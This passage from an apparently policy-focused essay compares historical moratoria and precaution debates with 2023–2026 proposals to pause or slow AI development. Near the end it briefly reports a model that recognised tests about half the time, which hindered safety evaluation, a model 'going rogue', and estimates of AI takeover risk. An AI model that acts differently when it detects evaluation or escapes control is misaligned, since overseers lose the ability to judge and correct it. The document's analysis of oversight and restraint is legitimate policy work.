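| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | 3 years | New funding policy | US government |
| EU approvals of GM crops | 5½ years | Labelling and tracing rules | EU governments and Commission |
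| Belgian nuclear phase-out | 22 years | None | Parliament |
| German nuclear phase-out | 24 years so far | None | Parliament |
| Swedish nuclear phase-out | 30 years | None | Parliament |
| 14-day limit in UK law | 36 years so far | None | Parliament |
| Commercial whaling | 40 years so far | Review by 1990 | Three quarters of votes |
| US supersonic flight over land | 52 years until the order to lift it | None | FAA |

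Halts with a stated exit condition tended to be short. All five of the halts before 2026 that ended within six years had one, and of the six longer halts only the whaling moratorium had anything similar. The whaling commission had promised only to *consider* new limits after its review, whereas the gain-of-function and GM conditions called for specific new rules that officials were already working on. The conditions may also have reflected an expectation that the halt would be short more than they caused it to be, since people who expect to restart are more likely to say when.

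Narrow halts can last a long time. The recombinant DNA moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment and was short, but the 14-day limit and the supersonic ban are also narrow, and both have lasted for decades. A narrow halt does restrict less while it lasts. Embryologists could still study the first two weeks of development, and airlines could still fly across America at ordinary speeds. This may help a narrow halt last, because fewer people have a strong reason to end it.

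The evidence is mixed on whether halts are shorter when scientists control them. Scientists ended the recombinant DNA halt quickly and relaxed their own 14-day guideline while the law stayed the same, but their bird flu pause lasted six times as long as they had planned. The Cambridge council took no longer than the scientists at Asilomar. Scientists also want to resume their research, so a short halt under their control may mean that they had learned enough or were merely impatient. This doubt is stronger for AI companies, which lose money while they wait.

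None of the eleven halts before 2026 ended between its sixth and its twentieth year. Freitas-Groff similarly found that the effect of a vote fades mostly in the early decades and then levels off. The six long halts lasted about 170 years in total after their sixth year, and three of them ended if the supersonic order counts. They therefore ended at a rate of just under 2 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier example of an entrenched halt. At that rate, with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, humanity would have about a 5 per cent chance of dying out before such a halt ended.

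That estimate deserves very little confidence. The sample is small and not random. Different cases might fill the gap between six and twenty years, and halts that were quietly dropped after a few months are seldom recorded. The AI halts are too recent and too short to improve the estimate, since a company's ability to restart after 11 days doesn't show that a government could restart after ten years.

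National halts are also weak evidence of how long a worldwide halt would last. American farmers kept planting GM crops while the EU refused them, so evidence about the crops kept accumulating and foreign exporters pressed the EU to change its policy. Belgium can buy a reactor from a country that never stopped building them. Under a worldwide halt to AI, no country would still be producing such evidence or supplying the technology.

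Two of the halts were nearly worldwide. The recombinant DNA moratorium applied to scientists everywhere, but few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists who stopped wanted to start again. The whaling moratorium is a better comparison for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, because governments imposed it and some of them want it to be permanent. However, Japan could leave the whaling moratorium without endangering any other country, while a country that left a superintelligence halt might endanger all the others, which would give them much stronger reasons to stop it from leaving.

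## When precaution becomes an excuse for inaction

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. According to the commentary in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, the principle was the first global statement of the precautionary approach.

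Regulators have often used the lack of a proven causal link as an excuse to disregard a possible harm. By the time somebody proved the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease.

Principle 15 is modest. It blocks one argument against acting, but it does not make uncertainty a reason to act. Governments can still reject a measure because it costs too much or because the threat is slight. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein quotes a stronger version from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It covers any harm, not only serious or irreversible harm, and does not require the measures to be cost-effective.

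One of two principles Sunstein has proposed is the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which he sets out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under this principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm without knowing how large or likely it is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Suppose a foreign beetle turns up in one valley of an island, and nobody knows whether it will kill the native trees. Quarantining the valley costs £2 million a year, but it lets the government exterminate the beetle later if it proves dangerous. The government should stop paying once it knows the beetle is harmless.

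Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle recommends special precautions against the worst case when that case would be a catastrophe. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three grounds for it. People sometimes underrate the expected value of catastrophic losses: a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 million deaths sounds remote, but it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Politicians may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty, which differs from risk in that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. This principle can justify a permanent precaution, whereas the quarantine makes sense only while there is something to find out.

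### A principle that rules out everything

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls the weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible but argues that the strong ones give no guidance, because they rule out every course, including doing nothing. If regulators must prevent any activity that might do serious harm, they cannot approve a new heart drug that might kill some patients, or withhold it when other patients might die without it.

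People who find a strong precautionary principle helpful have usually noticed the risks of only one option. Someone worried about a drug's side effects thinks withholding it is the safe choice, while a patient's family may think giving it is safer.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by restricting the precautionary principle to cases where it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He took the conditions for such cases from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must include outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes, so a critic cannot defeat a precaution by inventing an absurd way it could end in disaster. If every option could end in catastrophe, his conditions fail and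 the principle does not apply, which avoids the contradiction.

People disagree about superintelligence partly because they disagree about whether the condition about gains holds. Someone who would be content with an ordinary lifespan may think it does, but it fails for anyone who values a possible 1,400 years of life as much as Bostrom's calculations assume.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases. It instead proposes a few precautionary practices from navigation that can't be ranked from weak to strong. For example, a captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn. The proposal fairly describes how careful people behave, but it is less useful for a decision nobody has faced before.

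One justification for attending to the worst case is aversion to ambiguity, which holds that people should give bad outcomes more weight when they cannot assign sharp probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends another, risk-avoidance, which holds that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. The choice between them affects how long a precaution should last. If researchers establish that a chemical has exactly a 1 per cent chance of poisoning a lake, risk-avoidance still justifies extra caution, but aversion to ambiguity no longer does.

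Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replied to Sunstein in 2014 that precaution should be proportionate. For him, this includes consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Suppose a health ministry adopts the rule "stop anything that could plausibly kill 1,000 people" and uses it to justify withdrawing a vaccine with possible side effects. If withdrawing the vaccine could plausibly let a disease kill 1,000 people, the rule forbids the withdrawal too. The ministry must then try a different rule, perhaps one that requires stronger evidence of harm, and apply it to both keeping and withdrawing the vaccine. If several precautions pass, it should choose the one with the fewest harmful side effects.

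Steel's requirement is the more useful of the two replies in everyday disputes, because anyone can apply it without first deciding whether probabilities are available. But it requires people to look for the harms of their own proposal, which they are often bad at.

### Why waiting looks free

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that people favour an option simply because it is the status quo. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them trade one for the other. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord point out that this may not be an error, since the students could have grown attached to their gifts.

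A study of Californian electricity customers is harder to explain that way. Researchers offered two groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

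Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harm caused by inaction to a smaller harm caused by action. Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in 10,000. Parents who refuse the vaccine because they could not bear to cause a death double their child's risk of dying.

Both biases favour whatever people think of as doing nothing, which means keeping a drug off the market if it has yet to be approved, but letting an industry continue if it is already running. The same official could therefore be too slow both to permit one product and to restrict another.

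### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. They devised it for human enhancement, but it works for anything that varies by degrees, including the pace of a technology:

1. Take someone who thinks that slowing AI development would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether speeding it up would be good.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask why the present pace is better than a slightly slower or a slightly faster one.
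4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Usually only a few values of such a quantity are local optima, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. The pace of AI depends on chip prices, investor mood and the supply of engineers, among other things, and nobody chose it by weighing safety against the deaths that a cure might prevent.

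Someone who wants AI development to go faster or slower passes Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. They give a similar example. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to the children they happen to get. He also seems to think parents already have too much influence, so his view may pass. People fail the test if they reject any change of pace but cannot say what is good about the current one. An advocate of a ten-year halt could likewise be asked why five or fifteen years would be worse, and would need something like Bostrom's formula for the best delay to answer.

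Transition costs are one legitimate reason to defend the status quo. Few people doubt that the metric system is better, but the United States might still be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate these costs, which arise only once, while the benefits of a change may be permanent. The comparison is less favourable for a temporary slowdown, since companies would pay to slow down and again to restart, for benefits that might last only a few years.

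Risk is another possible defence of the current pace, but only if the possible bad surprises outweigh the good ones. Irreversibility can make the bad ones weigh more. But if a government can speed up development later and cannot recall what a faster pace has released, it has a reason to slow down rather than keep exactly to the current pace.

The test is also less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. It is a better check on opposition to a 10 per cent slowdown than on opposition to a permanent ban.

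To deal with transition costs and risk, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. They imagine that a poison enters the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence. People restore it with a safe gene therapy whose effect is permanent. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. They argue that the therapy would therefore probably have been good even without the poison, since the result is the same.

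A version for AI could start with a new algorithm that would otherwise double the pace of development. Governments cap the size of training runs, which keeps the pace where it was. Years later, developers have exhausted the algorithm's benefits, and with the cap still in place, the pace is about to fall to half its old level. Someone who opposes slowing AI today would be consistent in lifting the cap at that point, but would need to explain why if they wanted to keep it.

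The analogy is imperfect because other things change while the cap is in place. Safety research might have made a fast pace acceptable in the meantime, or war might have made it more dangerous. A person could therefore judge the same cap differently at different times without being biased. The double reversal test is strongest when only the quantity in question has changed.

### "Wait for more research"

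In March 2001, President George W. Bush told four senators that he would not limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He cited, among other reasons, "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions. The following year, in a memo that later leaked, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep making the lack of scientific certainty a central issue. He warned that voters' views would change if they came to believe the science was settled. Luntz has since said he was wrong about the climate.

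Inaction here meant not regulating, and Principle 15 was aimed at exactly this argument for delay. A president could have had a respectable reason to wait, because some economists' models of sunk costs favour later controls. But those models rest on explicit assumptions about what people will learn by waiting and what the wait will cost. Luntz's advice was useful only while the uncertainty lasted, so his clients had a reason to hope nobody would resolve it.

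The evidence that people were causing global warming became stronger. The IPCC's 2001 report put the probability that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years at 66 per cent or more. Its 2007 report raised this to over 90 per cent, and its 2013 report put the probability that people had caused most of the warming since 1951 at over 95 per cent. Someone who sincerely wanted more evidence before acting could have said in 2001 how high the probability would need to be.

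Other arguments for delay do not dispute the science. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, identified twelve of them, in four groups:

| Group | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individuals should change their habits; other countries emit more; others will take advantage if we act |
| Push solutions that change little | New technology will solve the problem; our targets are already ambitious; fossil fuels are part of the solution; use incentives but no restrictions |
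| Emphasise the downsides | Only a perfect policy will do; controls threaten prosperity; controls hurt the poor |
| Surrender | Society cannot change enough; it is already too late |

*How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020) lists arguments made by people who may accept that climate change is a serious problem but still give the impression that acting on it is too expensive, pointless or somebody else's job. "Wait for more research" is not among these arguments, so agreeing to end a delay once certain scientific evidence is available would not stop people from making them.

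The typology describes arguments that people make, and some of these can be correct. For example, a fuel tax may hurt poor families. Someone who raises this in good faith will be interested in a rebate that compensates those families, while someone looking for an excuse will move on to another objection.

Supporters of climate policy can cause delay too. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) describes three ways they do so, including rejecting smaller steps and insisting on transforming society. A campaigner who helps to defeat a carbon tax because it is too small may leave the country with none.

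### Golden Rice

The other kind of inaction is not using a new technology, as with Golden Rice. Scientists added genes from corn and a soil bacterium to this rice so that the grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year. Half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

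Golden rice's inventors published their method in 2000. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade without the rice. Working backwards with an option model of the kind described earlier, they calculated that waiting made sense only if the government believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year.

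Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready to plant since the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture and development, disputed this in 2016. They reported that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice, and found little evidence that activists had caused the delay. Slow plant breeding, which no regulator could have prevented, therefore probably caused some of the lost years of life.

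That explanation does not cover what happened after approval. The Philippines allowed people to eat Golden Rice in 2019 and farmers to plant it in 2021, according to *From potential to progress* (2023), an article on the pro-biotechnology site Genetic Literacy Project. The first harvest, in late 2022, produced just over 100 tons. The government's rice institute, PhilRice, planned to supply every household at risk of vitamin A deficiency.

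In April 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit for growing the rice commercially and stopped work on an insect-resistant eggplant. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects on the environment. The court used this phrase from Principle 15 to block the crops, and it had a legal basis for doing so. Under Philippine rules, judges must apply the precautionary principle when the causal link is uncertain and give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt.

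The opponents have a serious case. *The Philippines Supreme Court Issues a Writ to Stop Commercial Propagation*, from the organic farming federation IFOAM, argues that the government approved the crops without following the law and that they could do irreversible damage to the ecosystem. If the added genes spread into traditional varieties, it may be impossible to remove them. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists that brought the case with Greenpeace and others, objects to modified crops more broadly. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, it criticises the country's risk assessment and monitoring, and says that corporate control of seeds could trap small farmers in debt. It sees poverty as the cause of malnutrition and wants the government to address poverty instead.

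Some of these objections would justify a delay. If officials broke the rules, a court can reasonably make them repeat the assessment. A government can also fix poor monitoring. But poverty may take decades to end, and a child who lacks vitamin A now cannot wait that long. Supplements and varied diets could help many of these children without the rice, so the harm from blocking it depends on how many children the other programmes miss.

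The court's reasoning is weakest where it demands full certainty, which no study can provide for any crop. The ban lasts until government agencies submit "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". The agencies can show compliance with the law, but nobody has said how much evidence would count as proof of safety. According to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, the original order also covered field testing, which could have produced some of that evidence. The court modified its decision in August 2024, and PhilRice now describes the order as a ban on commercial growing.

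PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025. By then government projects to support the rice had also stopped. Meanwhile, Filipino farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of genetically modified corn. In April 2026 the government approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG also wants the approval of that rice suspended.

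MASIPAG is at least consistent in opposing all these crops, while the country as a whole applies different standards to similar risks. Both sides lobby. ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, has worked with the seed company Bayer and an industry association to hold workshops for Philippine judges.

### Questions for anyone who proposes a delay

Both cases went wrong in ways that a few questions would have exposed:

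1. What do you expect to learn?
2. By when?
3. Who will act on it?
4. What will end the delay?
5. What do people lose in the meantime?
6. Do you apply the same standard to the irreversible effects of waiting?

The last question is Steel's consistency requirement in a form anyone can use in an argument. The table compares the two cases with the recombinant DNA moratorium, which was a better delay.

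| Question | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Power plant emissions, 2001 | Golden Rice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to learn? | How dangerous the experiments were and how to contain them | More about causes and solutions | Whether the crop is safe |
| By when? | A conference seven months later | No date | No date |
| Who acts? | The scientists who had stopped | A government opposed to limits | Regulators, then the courts |
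| What ends it? | Better assessment or containment | Nothing specific | Proof of safety and legal compliance |
| What is lost? | Months of research | Years of avoidable emissions | Vitamin A for children whom other programmes miss |
| Same standard for waiting? | Largely, as the halt was short and narrow | No | No, if the standard is full certainty |

Someone arguing for delay need not have a perfect answer to every question. Researchers seldom know when they will understand something, but they can set a date to review the decision and say what they would do if they had learned nothing by then. The person questioning them should also accept answers that favour the other side. A minister who says "we will know in two years, and if the leak rate is above 3 per cent we will ban it" has proposed a genuine delay rather than an excuse for inaction, even if an oil company suggested it.

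Someone who cannot answer the questions about learning may be refusing the technology or the regulation rather than delaying it. A person who thinks nobody should ever alter the genes of a staple crop should say so openly. Otherwise, scientists could spend years on safety studies that would never change that person's mind.

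## Proposals to slow AI, examined

Since 2023, people have proposed slowing AI for six months, a year or two, a decade, or permanently. Some want companies to stop now, while others only want governments to be able to stop them later. Few proposals cover all four things needed to judge them: what would start the slowdown, who would enforce it, what people would do in the meantime, and what would end it.

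### The six-month letter

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted companies to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and Musk started a new AI company the same year.

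Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter ignored existing misuse of AI and focused on hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei, who did not sign it, instead asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

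This is a good objection to a pause for research on models, but it is weaker against a pause for other purposes. For example, governments could have used 2023 to work out how to inspect data centres, which does not require an advanced model.

### Halts without a date

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2023 letter, released the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. This prohibition is a moratorium, because meeting the two conditions would end it. A government could measure public support with a vote, but scientific consensus is harder to measure because the statement does not specify whose opinion counts or how many experts may dissent. If a few dissenters were enough to block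 consensus, they could keep the moratorium in place, much as a minority of governments does with the moratorium on whaling.

Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty has no such conditions. States would monitor all large collections of AI chips, outlaw research on better algorithms and, if necessary, use force against a data centre that broke the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that genetically enhanced researchers might one day solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. Those researchers would first have to be born and grow up, and even if they succeeded, the treaty would remain in force until states agreed to end it.

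Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and halt development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had established safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The halt would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice that threshold, so the halt would affect every frontier AI company.

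The halt would end when officials had finished writing rules and set up a review process, whether or not anyone had learned how to make AI safe. The gain-of-function halt of 2014 had a similar condition and lasted three years. Only another act of Congress could end the ban on superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Computers already do this at many specialised tasks, so officials would have to decide how broad the advantage must be.

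Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both houses of Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

### Slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes delaying superintelligence by about ten years. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree on limits that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo says the decade would allow time to solve alignment (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) and to spread AI's benefits and power more widely.

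Weaker AI would keep transforming the economy during the delay. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If that AI also produced new medicines, the delay would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom assumes in his main calculations. The ten-year delay is close to the 9.4 years that his formula gives for a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. However, he would prefer to pause only once the system exists.

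Amodei wants a shorter slowdown. In September 2026 he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks the time would be more useful now than in 2023 because current models are powerful enough to teach researchers a great deal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation instead. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The government could also block models that presented an unacceptable risk.

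In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He expects Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version to delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps to it throughout. He expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

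Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. But if they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide less than half of even one extra year. The rest would have to come from agencies that extended the wait or blocked unsafe models. Lifland's colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield doubt that regulators can judge models one by one, since nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. The project instead favors capping the computing power that companies can use for AI research.

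### Christiano's pause for security

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, called for a pause in November 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them significantly.

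Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets from theft. If a company built a dangerous system and then delayed its use, a foreign government might steal it. The company would then be competing against its own technology and could no longer risk stopping. This is a reason to pause early rather than build the system quickly and study it afterwards.

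According to the blog thezvi, the pause would last until both security and alignment were ready. Security is easier to check, because a company can hire people to try to steal its secrets. Alignment could take far longer. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The present hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves, so a pause that kept those systems from improving might also delay the solution.

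### Which proposals can answer the questions

The table lists each proposal's terms. It omits the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which did not call for an immediate slowdown.

| Proposal | What starts it | Length | What ends it | Who enforces it | Work in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | A date | Companies, then governments | Shared safety rules |
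| Statement on Superintelligence | Adoption of the prohibition | Open | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A treaty | Unlimited | Nothing specific | States, by force if necessary | Perhaps research by enhanced people |
| Sanders–Casar halt | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Open | Federal rules and reviews | Federal department and courts | Writing the rules |
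| Sanders–Casar ban | Enactment | Permanent | A new law | The same | None required |
| *AI 2040* | A US–China deal | About ten years | Confidence in alignment | Both governments | Alignment and sharing benefits |
| Amodei's waiting period | Each much more capable model | 60–90 days, or longer | A date, unless an agency extends it | Government and evaluators | Testing and alignment |
| Christiano | Companies' decision to pause | Open | Readiness on security and alignment | Companies | Security and alignment |

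Christiano's proposal gives the best answer to what people should do during the pause, and a good but incomplete answer to what should end it. Its weakness is that it relies on companies to stop themselves. Amodei's waiting period has a clear end and purpose, but researchers may learn little about a new model in 60 days. The AI Futures Project specifies what it wants to learn and who would act. Its exit condition is high confidence that people can build superintelligence safely, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

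The 2023 letter proposed a pause with an end date but gave only a weak account of what would be different afterward. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition, but no institution exists to judge whether they have been met. The Sanders–Casar ban and the treaty are closer to refusals than to delays, and their supporters should defend them as refusals.

The AI Futures Project has since added a plan for what to do without a deal. Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, America should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The pause could therefore end in two ways, but American officials would have to judge China's intentions, and those who wanted to resume could easily declare the talks hopeless.

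### Building the ability to pause

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". By 28 July, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed, according to a count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026).

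The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, treats pacing as an if-then rule in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI.

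For now, Fist and colleagues recommend only policies that target serious and irreversible harms and are worth having even if the danger proves small. They also want to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising the most careful companies and countries, or creating a regulator that people could easily misuse. Their 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it, and better defences against engineered diseases. They call such measures "low-regret" because, like the disease defences in an ordinary pandemic, they would be useful anyway.

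The label fits some of the recommendations better than others. Tighter controls on chip exports might extend America's lead and give it more time, but they could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

Fist and colleagues also fear that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. According to Landes, voters already passed about 33 restrictive measures among the roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, mostly because of concern about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Grace, by contrast, thinks involving the public is not very dangerous.

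An invented example shows when preparing is better than pausing now. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI development will turn out to need a pause. A needed pause brings a benefit of 100, and any pause, needed or not, brings a loss of 8. Pausing now is worth 0.1 × 100 − 8 = 2. Preparing brings a loss of 1 and lets the government wait and pause only if it needs to. If *p* is the chance that the government is ready in time and pauses when needed, preparing is worth 0.1 × *p* × 92 − 1. This is better than doing nothing if *p* is above about 11 per cent, and better than pausing now if *p* is above about 33 per cent. If the chance of needing a pause is 30 per cent, *p* must be above about 83 per cent for preparing to be better than pausing now.

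*p* depends on several things going right. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the tools are ready in time, a 50 per cent chance that officials then recognise the danger, and a 50 per cent chance that they act on it, *p* is only 15 per cent. Preparation would still be worthwhile, but it would be a poor substitute for a pause.

The tools may well come too late. Fist and colleagues cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, and OpenAI and Anthropic leaders expect full automation by 2028. Christiano thinks the dangerous period could begin within a year. Several recommendations need money or legislation from Congress, and methods of verifying an agreement with China are still at the stage of prototypes and prize competitions. A halt inside the United States could start sooner, because Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may be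 enough to enforce it.

It is also doubtful that anyone would use the tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax them if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Testers later told OpenAI that they could not determine whether its model Astra was safe, partly because Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, but the company still released it.

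This problem calls for rules that take effect without a new decision. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should make radical efforts to keep their options open, because technology often advances faster than law. But an option that a president must approve during a crisis is worth less than a threshold that Congress has already written into law.

### Carlsmith on the limits and dangers of restraint

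Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, supports developing the ability to slow AI, which he calls "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it. If the next generation of AI would destroy humanity unless people had longer to prepare, a society unable to slow down would have no plan for surviving. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a lot, even though this would delay AI's benefits.

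He doubts whether real governments could do this well. They can track advanced chips, because so few companies make them, but research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, any chips that governments fail to track become more powerful. Suppose, with invented figures, that better algorithms triple what a chip can do each year, and that a country hides 10,000 chips. After four years, those chips could do the work of 810,000 chips running today's algorithms. A treaty that covered only chips would therefore become weaker every year. Christiano's pause also covers algorithms, but outsiders would struggle to check whether companies were complying.

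Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe. Green-lighting is harder to organise between countries, because inspectors may need to see secrets that a new system's owner does not want to share. Governments might therefore agree to stop before they agree on how to restart. If some AI development continued despite the halt, they might need, within a few years, a way to approve safer projects.

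Restraint could even increase the danger. An international body strong enough to control AI development might concentrate power, especially if it also ran the approved projects. Democracies might unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. A badly designed slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, or let unused advances build up and then reach society all at once. Carlsmith sees these as reasons to design restraint carefully, but still thinks people should try hard to make it possible.

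### The case against slowing down

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration prefers voluntary commitments to binding rules. But it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, and Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that he raised the possibility of further controls in July, after the Hugging Face break-in.

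The main argument against slowing AI is competition with China. Trump fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If America paused alone for a year, it could lose that whole lead.

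Opponents of a slowdown make their own irreversibility argument, that America can always slow down later but may never regain a lost lead. In most industries, companies and countries lose leads and win them back. A lead in AI would become permanent only if it reinforced itself, for instance because the best AI could design its successor faster than rival AIs could design theirs. Advocates of a pause expect that same process to make people lose control of AI. If progress is ordinary, America should be able to catch up again. Anyone who argues that a lost lead would be permanent therefore has to explain why the winner would control the AI it had built.

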